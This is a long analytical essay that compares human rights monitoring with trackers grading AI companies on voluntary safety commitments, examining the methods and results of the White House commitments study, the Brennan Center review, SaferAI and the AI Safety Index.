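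Historians describe the monitors' access to the conferences differently. Badalassi and Snyder write that governments authorised nonprofits to attend the official discussions in Vienna from 1986. Andrei Zagorski's chapter in the same book says the monitors never gained direct access and always had to work through Western governments, according to the summary in Pap's *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (2025). The two accounts can both be true if the nonprofits attended without taking part. In any case, individuals and organisations never obtained a right to submit complaints to the conference themselves.

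This reliance on governments put Helsinki Watch's independence in doubt. By 1982 its aims had come close to those of President Reagan, and its vice chair, Aryeh Neier, worried that people would see it as "a creature of the Reagan administration". He proposed an international federation, partly so that criticism of Moscow would also come from Western Europe. Eight national committees founded the federation that November. The Norwegian government largely funded its country's committee, while some committees consisted of one concerned person.

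### Did the monitoring matter?

*The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) argues that the human rights norms in the Final Act directly helped end communism in Eastern Europe, in part by giving opposition movements a common platform. Václav Havel, the Czechoslovak dissident who became president, told Helsinki Watch in 1990 that "perhaps without you, our revolution would not be". A Yugoslav dissident credited Neier in a letter with saving others from very long prison sentences.

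Two historians were more sceptical in a 2020 discussion that the blog Diplomatizzando reposted in *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020). Gottfried Niedhart saw too little proof that the Final Act was crucial in undermining the communist regimes. Vladislav Zubok, who grew up in the Soviet Union, doubted the impact of human rights activism and gave more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose leadership he called "the strangest accident in Soviet history". He also pointed to China, where the Communist leadership has resisted the same norms and stayed in power.

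The timing partly supports the sceptics. By 1982 the authorities had crushed organised dissent across most of the Eastern bloc, and Neier remembered that people at Helsinki Watch were generally pessimistic about ever having a significant effect there. But Douglas Selvage, another contributor to the book that Pap reviews, found in the security services' files that the services could not go as far as they wished, because their governments needed Western economic help and arms control agreements, and Western campaigners kept raising the prisoners' cases. On this account, the monitors supplied the facts, and the pressure came from trade and arms talks. This reading seems the most persuasive because it explains both why the repression succeeded for a time and why it had limits. It also suggests that publishing a breach is not enough by itself.

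### Making a finding hold up from outside

Few governments under investigation let investigators in, so human rights groups have developed ways to work without access. The most basic is to interview several witnesses separately and ask how each of them knows, since five people repeating what one neighbour told them count as one witness. Investigators then look for evidence that doesn't depend on memory, such as a hospital record, an official order or a photograph. The case against Yemen's Republican Guard combined villagers' accounts with mines that specialists could identify.

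Satellite images and material posted online have given monitors much more evidence. After soldiers drove the Rohingya minority out of western Myanmar in 2017, satellite images showed hundreds of burnt villages that outsiders could not visit. The images could date the fires but not identify who lit them, so investigators still needed the refugees' testimony. Online videos need more care, because people recycle old footage and add false captions. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide that the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley issued in 2020, advises investigators to preserve the original file, trace who first posted it, and match landmarks, weather and shadows to the claimed place and time.

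Investigators should also say how sure they are. UN inquiries commonly use "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The UN mission on Myanmar, which the government refused to admit, conducted 875 interviews and used this lower standard. It is defensible because the result is a report rather than a prison sentence, but readers need to know which standard the investigators applied. Before publication, a careful organisation also sends its findings to the accused, allows reasonable time for a reply, and prints the reply or records that none came.

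A tracker of AI companies could apply the same care to testimony. Two former employees who describe the same skipped evaluation are useful witnesses if each was involved in it, but much less useful if both read about it in the same internal message. An email or a test log would be stronger evidence than either kind of testimony.

### Shadow reports to the United Nations

Evidence that meets these standards still needs someone to act on it, and the main UN human rights treaties provide a regular occasion for that. Each state that has joined a treaty reports periodically to a committee of independent experts, and nonprofits submit their own accounts, known as shadow or parallel reports. The committee normally draws up questions, puts them to the government's delegation at a public meeting, and publishes its concerns and recommendations as "concluding observations". A good shadow report therefore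 follows the treaty article by article, identifies what the official report left out, and suggests questions that a busy committee member could ask.

Under this procedure, the nonprofit's finding remains its own claim until the committee adopts it. Adoption turns a claim that the government could have dismissed as propaganda into the view of a body that the government agreed to answer to. However, the committees cannot compel states to follow their recommendations, and many states report years late.

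Several of the committees can also rule on complaints from individuals. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, proposes that these rulings may improve human rights in repressive countries when civil society groups help victims file complaints and then publicise the rulings. If that is right, the committees provide an official judgement that campaigners cannot issue, and rely on campaigners to help bring cases and publicise the results.

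### What happens after governments are named and shamed

Political scientists have turned to statistics because individual successes and failures are both easy to find. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) was the first global analysis and covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Hafner-Burton measured publicity from three sources: Amnesty International's press releases and background reports (more than 13,000 documents), articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights. Each country received a yearly score from 0 to 3, according to how many of the three sources had criticised it. She compared this publicity with two measures of abuse. One rated killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment from 0 to 8, and the other rated violations of political rights from 0 to 6.

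The results differed by type of abuse. Governments often improved political rights after criticism, by holding elections or passing laws that allowed more participation. Killing and torture rarely stopped and sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. Some governments can change a law more easily than they can control their police or militias. Others use terror to cancel out the reforms, as when Robert Mugabe's supporters in Zimbabwe beat opposition members during the 2008 election until their candidate withdrew.

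Anyone who scores companies should care whether a reform changes practice or exists only on paper. Publishing a policy, like passing a law, is easy and visible, so public criticism may well produce more policies without much change in how staff behave.

Amanda Murdie and David Davis reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2012, which they summarise in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*. They studied about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, with roughly 1,300 observations that each covered one country in one year. They took their record of criticism from Reuters news reports. Each entry recorded who did what to whom, such as Human Rights Watch making a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. Criticism by human rights organisations helped only when the country also had many such organisations at home, or when other governments, international bodies or individuals abroad joined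 in. Pressure from abroad mattered more than local organisations and could work without them.

Other studies from the same year also contradict the more pessimistic half of Hafner-Burton's findings. Jacqueline DeMeritt found that international condemnation was associated with less killing by governments, and Matthew Krain found that it was associated with less severe killing in genocides and political mass murders already under way. Who makes the criticism seems to matter too. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, where governments comment on one another's records, a state is more likely to accept a recommendation from a friendly government than an identical one from another government, although accepting it is only another promise.

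All of these studies have to deal with selection, because nobody chooses targets for criticism at random. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among Amnesty's ten most frequent targets, which also included the United Kingdom and the United States. Earlier research that Hafner-Burton cites found that Amnesty reported more on powerful countries and on those whose abuses involved Western governments.

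How campaigners choose their targets and timing can bias the results in either direction. If they speak up when they see a crackdown coming, abuses will rise after the criticism even if it did some good. If they speak up at the worst moment of a crisis, abuses will probably fall afterwards even if the criticism had no effect. Campaigners may also prefer targets they expect to give way. Hafner-Burton tries to correct for this with instrumental variables, factors that affect how much publicity a country attracts but have no separate effect on its abuses. Good ones are hard to find, since a country's wealth or military power could influence both the publicity and the abuses.

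Two further problems are harder to correct. A government that behaves well because it fears exposure never appears in the data as a success. The scores for abuse come from written reports, mainly by the US State Department, that draw on the work of nonprofits. Better monitoring can therefore make a country look worse when only the information has improved. The statistics support only the modest conclusion that criticism can help, more often when others join in, but can't be relied on to stop the worst conduct.

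### Scoring companies on human rights

Two projects have applied this kind of monitoring to companies, using methods much like those of the AI trackers. Ranking Digital Rights, which the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon founded at the Washington think-tank New America, published its first ranking of internet and telephone companies in 2015. It grades companies on what they disclose about governance, freedom of expression and privacy. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which a group of investors and nonprofits set up, published its first results in 2017, covering 98 companies in farming, clothing, mining and oil.

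Both begin with international standards and break them into indicators. One indicator at Ranking Digital Rights covers government demands for users' data. Researchers divide it into questions, such as whether the company publishes the number of demands it receives and whether it lists them by country. Full disclosure on a question earns 100 points, partial disclosure 50 and none 0, and the indicator's score is the average. A second researcher reviews the first one's work. The company then sees the preliminary findings and can point to documents the researchers missed, but a private assurance earns no points unless the company publishes it.

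The Benchmark takes its indicators largely from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which governments endorsed in 2011. It too lets companies comment and supply further public information. Its original method based a fifth of a company's score on how the company responded to serious allegations against it. This is useful because it brings in evidence that the company did not write, but researchers are more likely to hear of allegations from places with a free press and active unions.

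The scores have mostly been low. Google led the first Ranking Digital Rights index with 65%. Twitter led the 2020 edition with 53%, but the researchers had added many indicators by then, so the lower figure does not show that companies had become more secretive. In the Benchmark's 2020 round, nearly half of the companies scored zero on every indicator for human rights due diligence, which means finding and dealing with the harm a business may cause. The Benchmark's average is also hard to compare across years because the organisers have changed the method and the list of companies.

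Charitable foundations have funded most of Ranking Digital Rights' work. The Benchmark became part of the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that started with money from the British, Danish and Dutch governments and the insurer Aviva. The Benchmark published further rounds in 2022 and 2023. Ranking Digital Rights has since joined the Alliance too, and in 2025 it issued a new edition on the largest technology companies.

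Twitter came first again in April 2022, with 56%. Elon Musk bought the company that October and dismissed its human rights team the following month. The score fairly reflected the policies Twitter had disclosed that spring, but users could not tell from it how long the company would keep the staff responsible for them.

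## How is a general promise turned into a score?

Wang and colleagues place their study of the White House commitments in the same tradition as Ranking Digital Rights. Their study is the most detailed public attempt to score AI companies on voluntary commitments, and they give a reason for every point they awarded or refused. Readers can therefore see how the researchers turned the White House's wording of a promise into a percentage, and can disagree with them at any step.

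### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues turned excerpts from the commitments into 30 indicators. The promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses became two indicators, and the promise of public reporting became seven. Each company received one point or zero on each indicator, which meant 480 decisions across 16 companies. They chose yes-or-no scoring because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement, though they concede that it discards information.

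A company's total is the share of the 30 points it earns, so commitments that the researchers divided into more parts count for more. Public reporting makes up nearly a quarter of the total, and rewards for outsiders only a fifteenth. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which helps to sell them, and this earns as much as running a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model. The longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues also shows the results with all eight commitments weighted equally, which lowers the average from 53% to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google into third place.

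Dividing a promise into separate indicators can also change what it requires. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these two options as separate indicators. Google added AI systems to its existing programme but did not set up a new one, so it received one point out of two, although it seems to have done everything it promised. Adobe, Amazon, Inflection and Meta also received half marks. If either action had been enough for full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%, and Google would have tied with Anthropic for second place overall.

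### What counted as evidence

Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They argue that this is fairer because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. It also means that a journalist's evidence that a company had broken a commitment could not lower its score.

The researchers collected each company's main documents, such as system cards, safety frameworks, research papers and blog posts. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything else that might satisfy each indicator, and checked the pages it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

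Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About half of the final scores are 1, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, and 75.6% is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The paper attributes the disagreements to the vagueness of the commitments and the uneven detail of the companies' documents.

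Ranking Digital Rights shows companies their draft scores, but Wang and colleagues do not mention doing so. The companies' replies might have caught some mistakes. For instance, the paper lists Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship at the end of 2024, although Google had announced Gemini 1.5 that February.

### One indicator, two companies

Under the third commitment, companies promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues turned this into the indicator "Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel". To earn the point, a company must show that only authorised staff who need the weights for their work can access them. The controls must apply specifically to weights, so restrictions on data or code do not count.

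The scorers gave Google the point on the grounds that it "applies access controls to ensure only necessary personnel have access for business purposes". The source appears to be a Google document about how it protects its production services in general. They gave Cohere nothing, although it had written that only authorised employees who needed cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their role could use them. The scorers replied that securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing model weights.

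That is a reasonable objection to Cohere's evidence, but it seems to apply to Google's as well, since the reason given for Google's point does not mention weights either. OpenAI had better evidence because it had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including model weights. On the criterion as written, OpenAI deserved its point and Google probably did not. This was Google's only point for weight security, so without it Google would have scored zero on the whole commitment, as other companies did.

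### The results

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average in the published results is 53.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 54% and the journal's web page for Wang and colleagues gives 52%.

The averages for the individual commitments vary much more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
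| Identifying AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The last figure comes from the abstract, but the results section gives 22.9%. The difference is due to Palantir, which builds software around other companies' models. The text lists it among the 11 companies that scored zero for weight security, but the detailed tables give it full marks because it does not develop frontier models. Palantir's overall score is 37% if the text is right and 47% if the tables are.

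The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Forum membership alone earned two points for sharing information, but those points are worth only 7 percentage points, so they don't explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories, most of which belong to the Forum, were already operating in ways that fitted the commitments. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that signing changed anything.

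### What a zero means

A company could score zero because it had done nothing, had not written about what it did, or had written too little to satisfy the scorers. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

Other evidence sometimes shows that a zero reflects a real gap in testing. Meta received no point for the breadth of its red-teaming, partly because the researchers found no sign that it tested whether models could copy themselves, one of the risks named in the commitments. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, had already reported a Meta spokesperson saying that the company did not test specifically for self-replication, although it did assess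 autonomous cyber capabilities, which might be a precursor.

No comparable admission exists for most of the zeros on weight security, where companies have a security reason to say little. Wang and colleagues still defend judging them on disclosure because the commitments were public, the companies say they favour transparency, and one aim of the exercise was to earn the public's trust. They add that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

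This last argument is fairly strong, because the points did not require much detail. Anthropic earned one for indicating that it had an insider risk programme, and disclosing that seems unlikely to help a spy. But the argument is only a reason for companies to say more, not evidence that those that said nothing left their weights unprotected. The 17% is best read as a measure of how much companies disclose about weight security, and the abstract's phrase "systemically poor performance" is stronger than the evidence supports.

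The ranking depends on how one scores a lack of disclosure. The first column below gives the published totals, with Palantir's taken from the text. The second recalculates them without the three indicators on weight security, where companies have the strongest case for secrecy. The third gives the paper's scores for public reporting alone, where failing to publish is itself a breach.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Without weight security | Public reporting only |
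|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 81% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 81% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 70% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 74% | 71% |
| IBM | 53% | 59% | 86% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| Cohere | 43% | 48% | 71% |
| Adobe | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| Inflection | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| Palantir | 37% | 41% | 43% |
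| Scale AI | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 41% | 57% |
| Apple | 13% | 15% | 14% |

Leaving out weight security changes little at the top or bottom of the ranking, although Google now ties with Anthropic, and Meta passes Amazon to tie with Microsoft. Counting only public reporting changes the ranking much more, with OpenAI falling from first to joint sixth, behind IBM and Nvidia. Apple is last in all of these rankings.

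Even the third column calls for some caution, because it rests on seven indicators that the scorers applied unevenly. On the indicator for reporting a model's limitations, OpenAI got no point because its o1 system card described a number of safety challenges but did not cover limitations comprehensively. Cohere got the point for listing the languages its model supports.

A point does not prove that a company kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for positive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents them from detecting child sexual exploitation. The commitment on external red-teaming covered every major release in scope, but Nvidia received the point for taking part in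 a public red-teaming event in 2023, before it had released the model on which the study scores it.

Two checkers can also read the same public programme in opposite ways. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties because they judged that the programme did include model issues. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so loosely worded that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied. If he is right, OpenAI could have kept its promise on either reading, and the disagreement is only about how good the bounty is.

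### Promises written for other companies

The commitments were mostly about building powerful AI models, but some companies that signed them do little of that. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in different ways. For example, eight of the 16 companies did not make models that generate sound or images, and the scorers gave all eight full marks for identifying such content. This is why the average for that commitment is so high, although the other eight companies still averaged 84%.

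Giving a company full marks for a promise that does not apply to it raises its total without measuring its conduct. Leaving out the four indicators for the eight companies they do not fit lowers Inflection from 37% to 27%, Cohere from 43% to 35%, and Nvidia from 50% to 42%. Anthropic falls from 80% to 77%, level with Google. This method seems fairer than awarding full marks, but it makes totals harder to compare because companies are then scored on different numbers of indicators.

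Nvidia is best known for its chips, but it can reasonably be judged as a model developer because it also trains models. The September 2023 text it signed covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Nvidia also scored 86% on public reporting, so it was capable of meeting the standard.

Nvidia has better grounds to object to its zero for weight security. The companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but the researchers scored Nvidia on Nemotron-4 340B, whose weights anyone can download. Meta and Stability AI also received zeros for models with downloadable weights. The promise still matters for these companies' models before release, and for any they keep private. But no one needs to steal weights that a company gives away, so a zero for Nvidia should be less worrying than a zero for a company whose most powerful model is secret.

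Apple can reasonably complain that it had less time than the other companies. It signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, while the others had at least 15 months. It earned its four points by joining a US government consortium on AI safety, describing its models' capabilities, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. It had said it would label AI-generated images, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started doing so.

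The complaint that the commitments were meant for frontier developers explains less of Apple's score. Apple lost six of the seven points for public reporting, and it could have earned several of them by publishing a few paragraphs about its models, for example on what they are suitable for and where they fail. The scorers were strict on one of the six. Apple had published some safety evaluations, but the criterion required tests for severe risks such as chemical or biological weapons, which the promise covers only with the phrase "areas such as dangerous capabilities". Even with that point, Apple would have scored 17% overall and come last.

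Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify which kind of company each promise is for. That would help, but the companies share responsibility for what they sign. Palantir voluntarily signed a promise to protect model weights and received the same public credit as companies that had weights to protect.

### Asking the companies

For *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies directly what they had done under a different set of promises, the AI Elections Accord. Companies announced the accord in Munich in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Like the White House text, it has eight commitments and no monitoring body. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 signatories, ten of which had also signed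 the White House commitments.

The companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half provided an update for the accord's own website that September. In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27, and 12 answered. Only six responded on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

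The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partially met, or "not met or no information provided". The researchers accepted the companies' claims without checking them against outside sources, and kept each company's best rating from the three rounds. A company could therefore improve its result by writing a fuller letter. Amazon's answer to Warner earned only "partially met" for its technology against deceptive content and its risk assessments, but its later email raised both ratings to "met".

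Not responding lowered a company's ratings, as it had in the White House study. Nearly two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent nothing in that round. In its company-by-company ratings, the Brennan Center (2025) marks Anthropic and Adobe "Commitment not met" eight times each because they did not answer its email, though both had reported elsewhere and their final ratings are much better. A reader who saw only those rows might think the two companies had broken every promise in the accord.

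The Brennan Center was more consistent about promises that did not apply to a company. It marked the chip designer Arm "not applicable" on four commitments, such as detecting deceptive content. But it rated Anthropic "partially met" on technology against deceptive content, partly because the company had not mentioned any tool for identifying where content came from. Wang and colleagues had given Anthropic full marks on the similar White House promise because the company makes no images or sound.

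The Center's letters to companies that had signed the White House commitments also asked about those promises, although its report rates only the accord. It published the replies, the first of which is from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025). Inflection's reply suggests that a company can score zero for practices it has but has not made public. Wang and colleagues had given Inflection no points for weight security. On 16 January 2025, 16 days after their cut-off, the company wrote that it encrypted its weights and let only authorised staff handle them, after additional background checks. Publishing this on its website a month earlier would probably have earned Inflection one or two points and raised its total from 37% to 40% or 43%, even with no change in its security.

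Microsoft's reply to the Brennan Center also included information that might have changed one of OpenAI's scores, which suggests that a right of reply could give scorers useful evidence. Wang and colleagues did not give OpenAI a point for helping citizens to understand AI. They knew of a $2 million fund that it had set up with Microsoft, but thought the published description covered only what AI can do and not its limitations or effects. Microsoft said the fund's grants had paid for training in how older people could use AI safely and view information critically, and for courses on AI threats for election officials.

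Asking companies about their compliance has its own weaknesses. Press and policy staff wrote many of the replies and chose what to mention. A company may also count something as compliance that an outsider would not. Meta, for example, has claimed to meet the White House promise on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Many companies prefer not to answer at all. As Donald Trump prepared to return to the White House, FedScoop found only a handful willing to say publicly whether they were keeping the commitments they had made under Biden.

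The Brennan Center concluded that companies had gained public goodwill for signing the accord without having to account for what they did next. Some had reported substantial progress, but outsiders often could not verify it, because the accord set no measures of success and gave nobody the right to audit the claims. The Center wants enforceable regulation. For any future accord, it proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits and that a board of experts from universities and civil society supervise the auditors.

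## How do trackers grade safety frameworks, and what if a company rewrites its promise?

Wang and colleagues could measure 16 companies against a single text, but the companies that signed in Seoul promised to write their own safety frameworks. A tracker therefore has to decide what a good framework contains before it can grade one. It also has to decide what to do when a company replaces its framework with a weaker one, as several have done.

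### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories in February 2025, as the deadline for their frameworks passed. Anthropic came first with a B-, and six companies received an F. It found that ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment.

The ten probably include some companies that published nothing and others that published too little. Six of the original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) are not among the 12 companies that SaferAI later credited with a framework. These may be the six that received an F. Meta and xAI had published documents, but xAI's was a draft. xAI did not publish the final version until August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety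 Index* (2026), a half-yearly scorecard from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

The tracker's author told readers not to take the grades too seriously. They were one opinionated take on how good the commitments were as written and, where there was evidence, how well companies had carried them out. Each grade combines the two, so Anthropic may have lost marks for either. The count of ten is easier to interpret because it covers only whether companies did what they had promised. The Midas Project also found vague risk thresholds across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, which probably helps explain why none scored higher than a B-.

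The author planned to update the tracker as policies changed. The February 2025 grades may be out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all issued new frameworks since then.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI's ratings cover only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues group their 65 criteria under four headings: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process. Some criteria carry more weight than others. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. A revision can lower a company's rating. Longterm Wiki, which compiles findings from other sources, reports that SaferAI cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 after Anthropic changed its policy in October 2024.

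AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's solo project, focuses more on what companies do, including the safety research they publish. He also runs a companion site, AI Safety Claims, which reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe. He last updated both sites in September 2025, so neither covers the 2026 revisions.

### The AI Safety Index

The index covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition, its fourth, grades nine companies. The institute chose them mainly for how capable their models were on a public leaderboard and for their continued investment in new ones, and it included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Companies did not need to have signed any commitments to be included. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so a low grade for either cannot mean that it broke them.

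The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (six indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers;
- current harms (nine), such as results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks (four), for which the institute borrowed SaferAI's four headings;
- existential safety (four), meaning plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
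- governance and accountability (four), mostly the treatment of whistleblowers;
- information sharing (ten), which includes signing and keeping voluntary commitments.

The evidence came from public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and from five companies' answers to a survey. The institute cannot check the companies' claims, and it assumes their official reports are true. Seven outside experts then did the grading, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

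Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains closest to their own expertise. The indicators had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mainly on a company's whistleblowing policy and another mainly on its legal structure. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | Overall |
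|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
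| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

The Seoul commitments are one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The institute records whether a company signed, whether it published a framework, and how far it has implemented that framework. Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still doing so. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI) have published no framework. The institute cites the company's own survey answer for Anthropic's status, but gives no source for the status of xAI, which did not return the survey. The institute does not check each of the eight paragraphs of the Seoul text separately, so this indicator is a weak check of whether companies kept the commitments.

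The frameworks domain is a much fuller assessment of what companies wrote. For example, the grading sheets compare how companies define the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's definition starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a separate document on its legal obligations, but reserves its main policy for more extreme catastrophes. Google DeepMind gives no figure. xAI received a D despite giving figures, and one criticism was that crossing its thresholds does not lead to any particular decision.

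Reviewers also departed from the printed grading scale, which defines an F in this domain as "no credible framework". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks but received a D-, partly because the reviewers credited them for having safety teams. That may be a fair view of the companies, but it makes the grade less useful as a measure of their frameworks.

### What the letters hide

On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0 and an A- 3.7, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's six domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. They average 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66.

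The likely explanation is that the institute averages the exact domain scores but rounds each one down to a letter for the scorecard. All nine published scores fit this, since each is higher than the average of that company's letter grades, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some scores would probably be lower than that average.

The overall grades seem to follow the same rule. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it is graded C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the scorecard shows a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported the C, but the Future of Life Institute's results chapter lists the same 2.28 as a C+. The institute's web page for the index describes a scale with no pluses or minuses.

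Other grades were just as close to a cutoff. Meta rose from a D to a D+ with 0.02 to spare, and Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, a change of one full letter by one of them would have moved a company's overall score by one seventh of one sixth, or about 0.024, and by more if fewer reviewers graded it. So one reviewer's opinion in one domain could have cancelled Meta's improvement, and probably OpenAI's decline too. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators since the previous edition, so a small change in a grade doesn't necessarily mean that the company's conduct changed.

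The larger gaps are more reliable. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 and Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69, and only broad disagreement among the reviewers would reverse either lead. Readers can put some trust in the order of the top four companies and in their distance from the other five, but very little in a plus or minus on a grade.

The judgement would be hard to repeat. The institute publishes its evidence, so another panel could grade it. But individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that seven reviewers agreed or that their grades ranged from A to F. Wang and colleagues reported how often their two scorers agreed, but the index has no comparable figure. The written comments do show some disagreement. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in these companies' favour that there were no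 reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but the institute could preserve it and still publish the range of grades in each domain.

### Where the trackers agree and differ

Trackers agree most about whether a framework exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and SaferAI both count 12 companies with published policies. The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all mark Mistral down. Mistral was nearly 16 months past the Seoul deadline when the institute finished collecting evidence.

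The trackers also broadly agree about which companies are ahead. Anthropic came first in The Midas Project's grades and in the index, and second in the White House study. OpenAI came first in that study by one point out of 30 but is well behind Anthropic in the index. Anthropic's biggest lead over OpenAI in the index is in governance, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI has a C. That domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, which are not among the eight White House commitments.

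The trackers differ most in how harshly they grade. OpenAI earned 83% in the White House study and a C in the index. For each promise, Wang and colleagues gave a point if the company adequately disclosed a step towards keeping it, while the institute's reviewers asked whether a company's practices were good enough for the risks. A company can therefore do well in the study and badly in the index, particularly if its promises were modest.

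Some differences arise because the trackers grade different companies. SaferAI ranked G42 near the top, but the index leaves it out and focuses on the developers of the most capable models.

Agreement between trackers is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the frameworks domain of its index, though the institute's own reviewers did the scoring. For existential safety, it started from AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and extended the list to May 2026. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could also appear in the index.

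### Four pledges to pause

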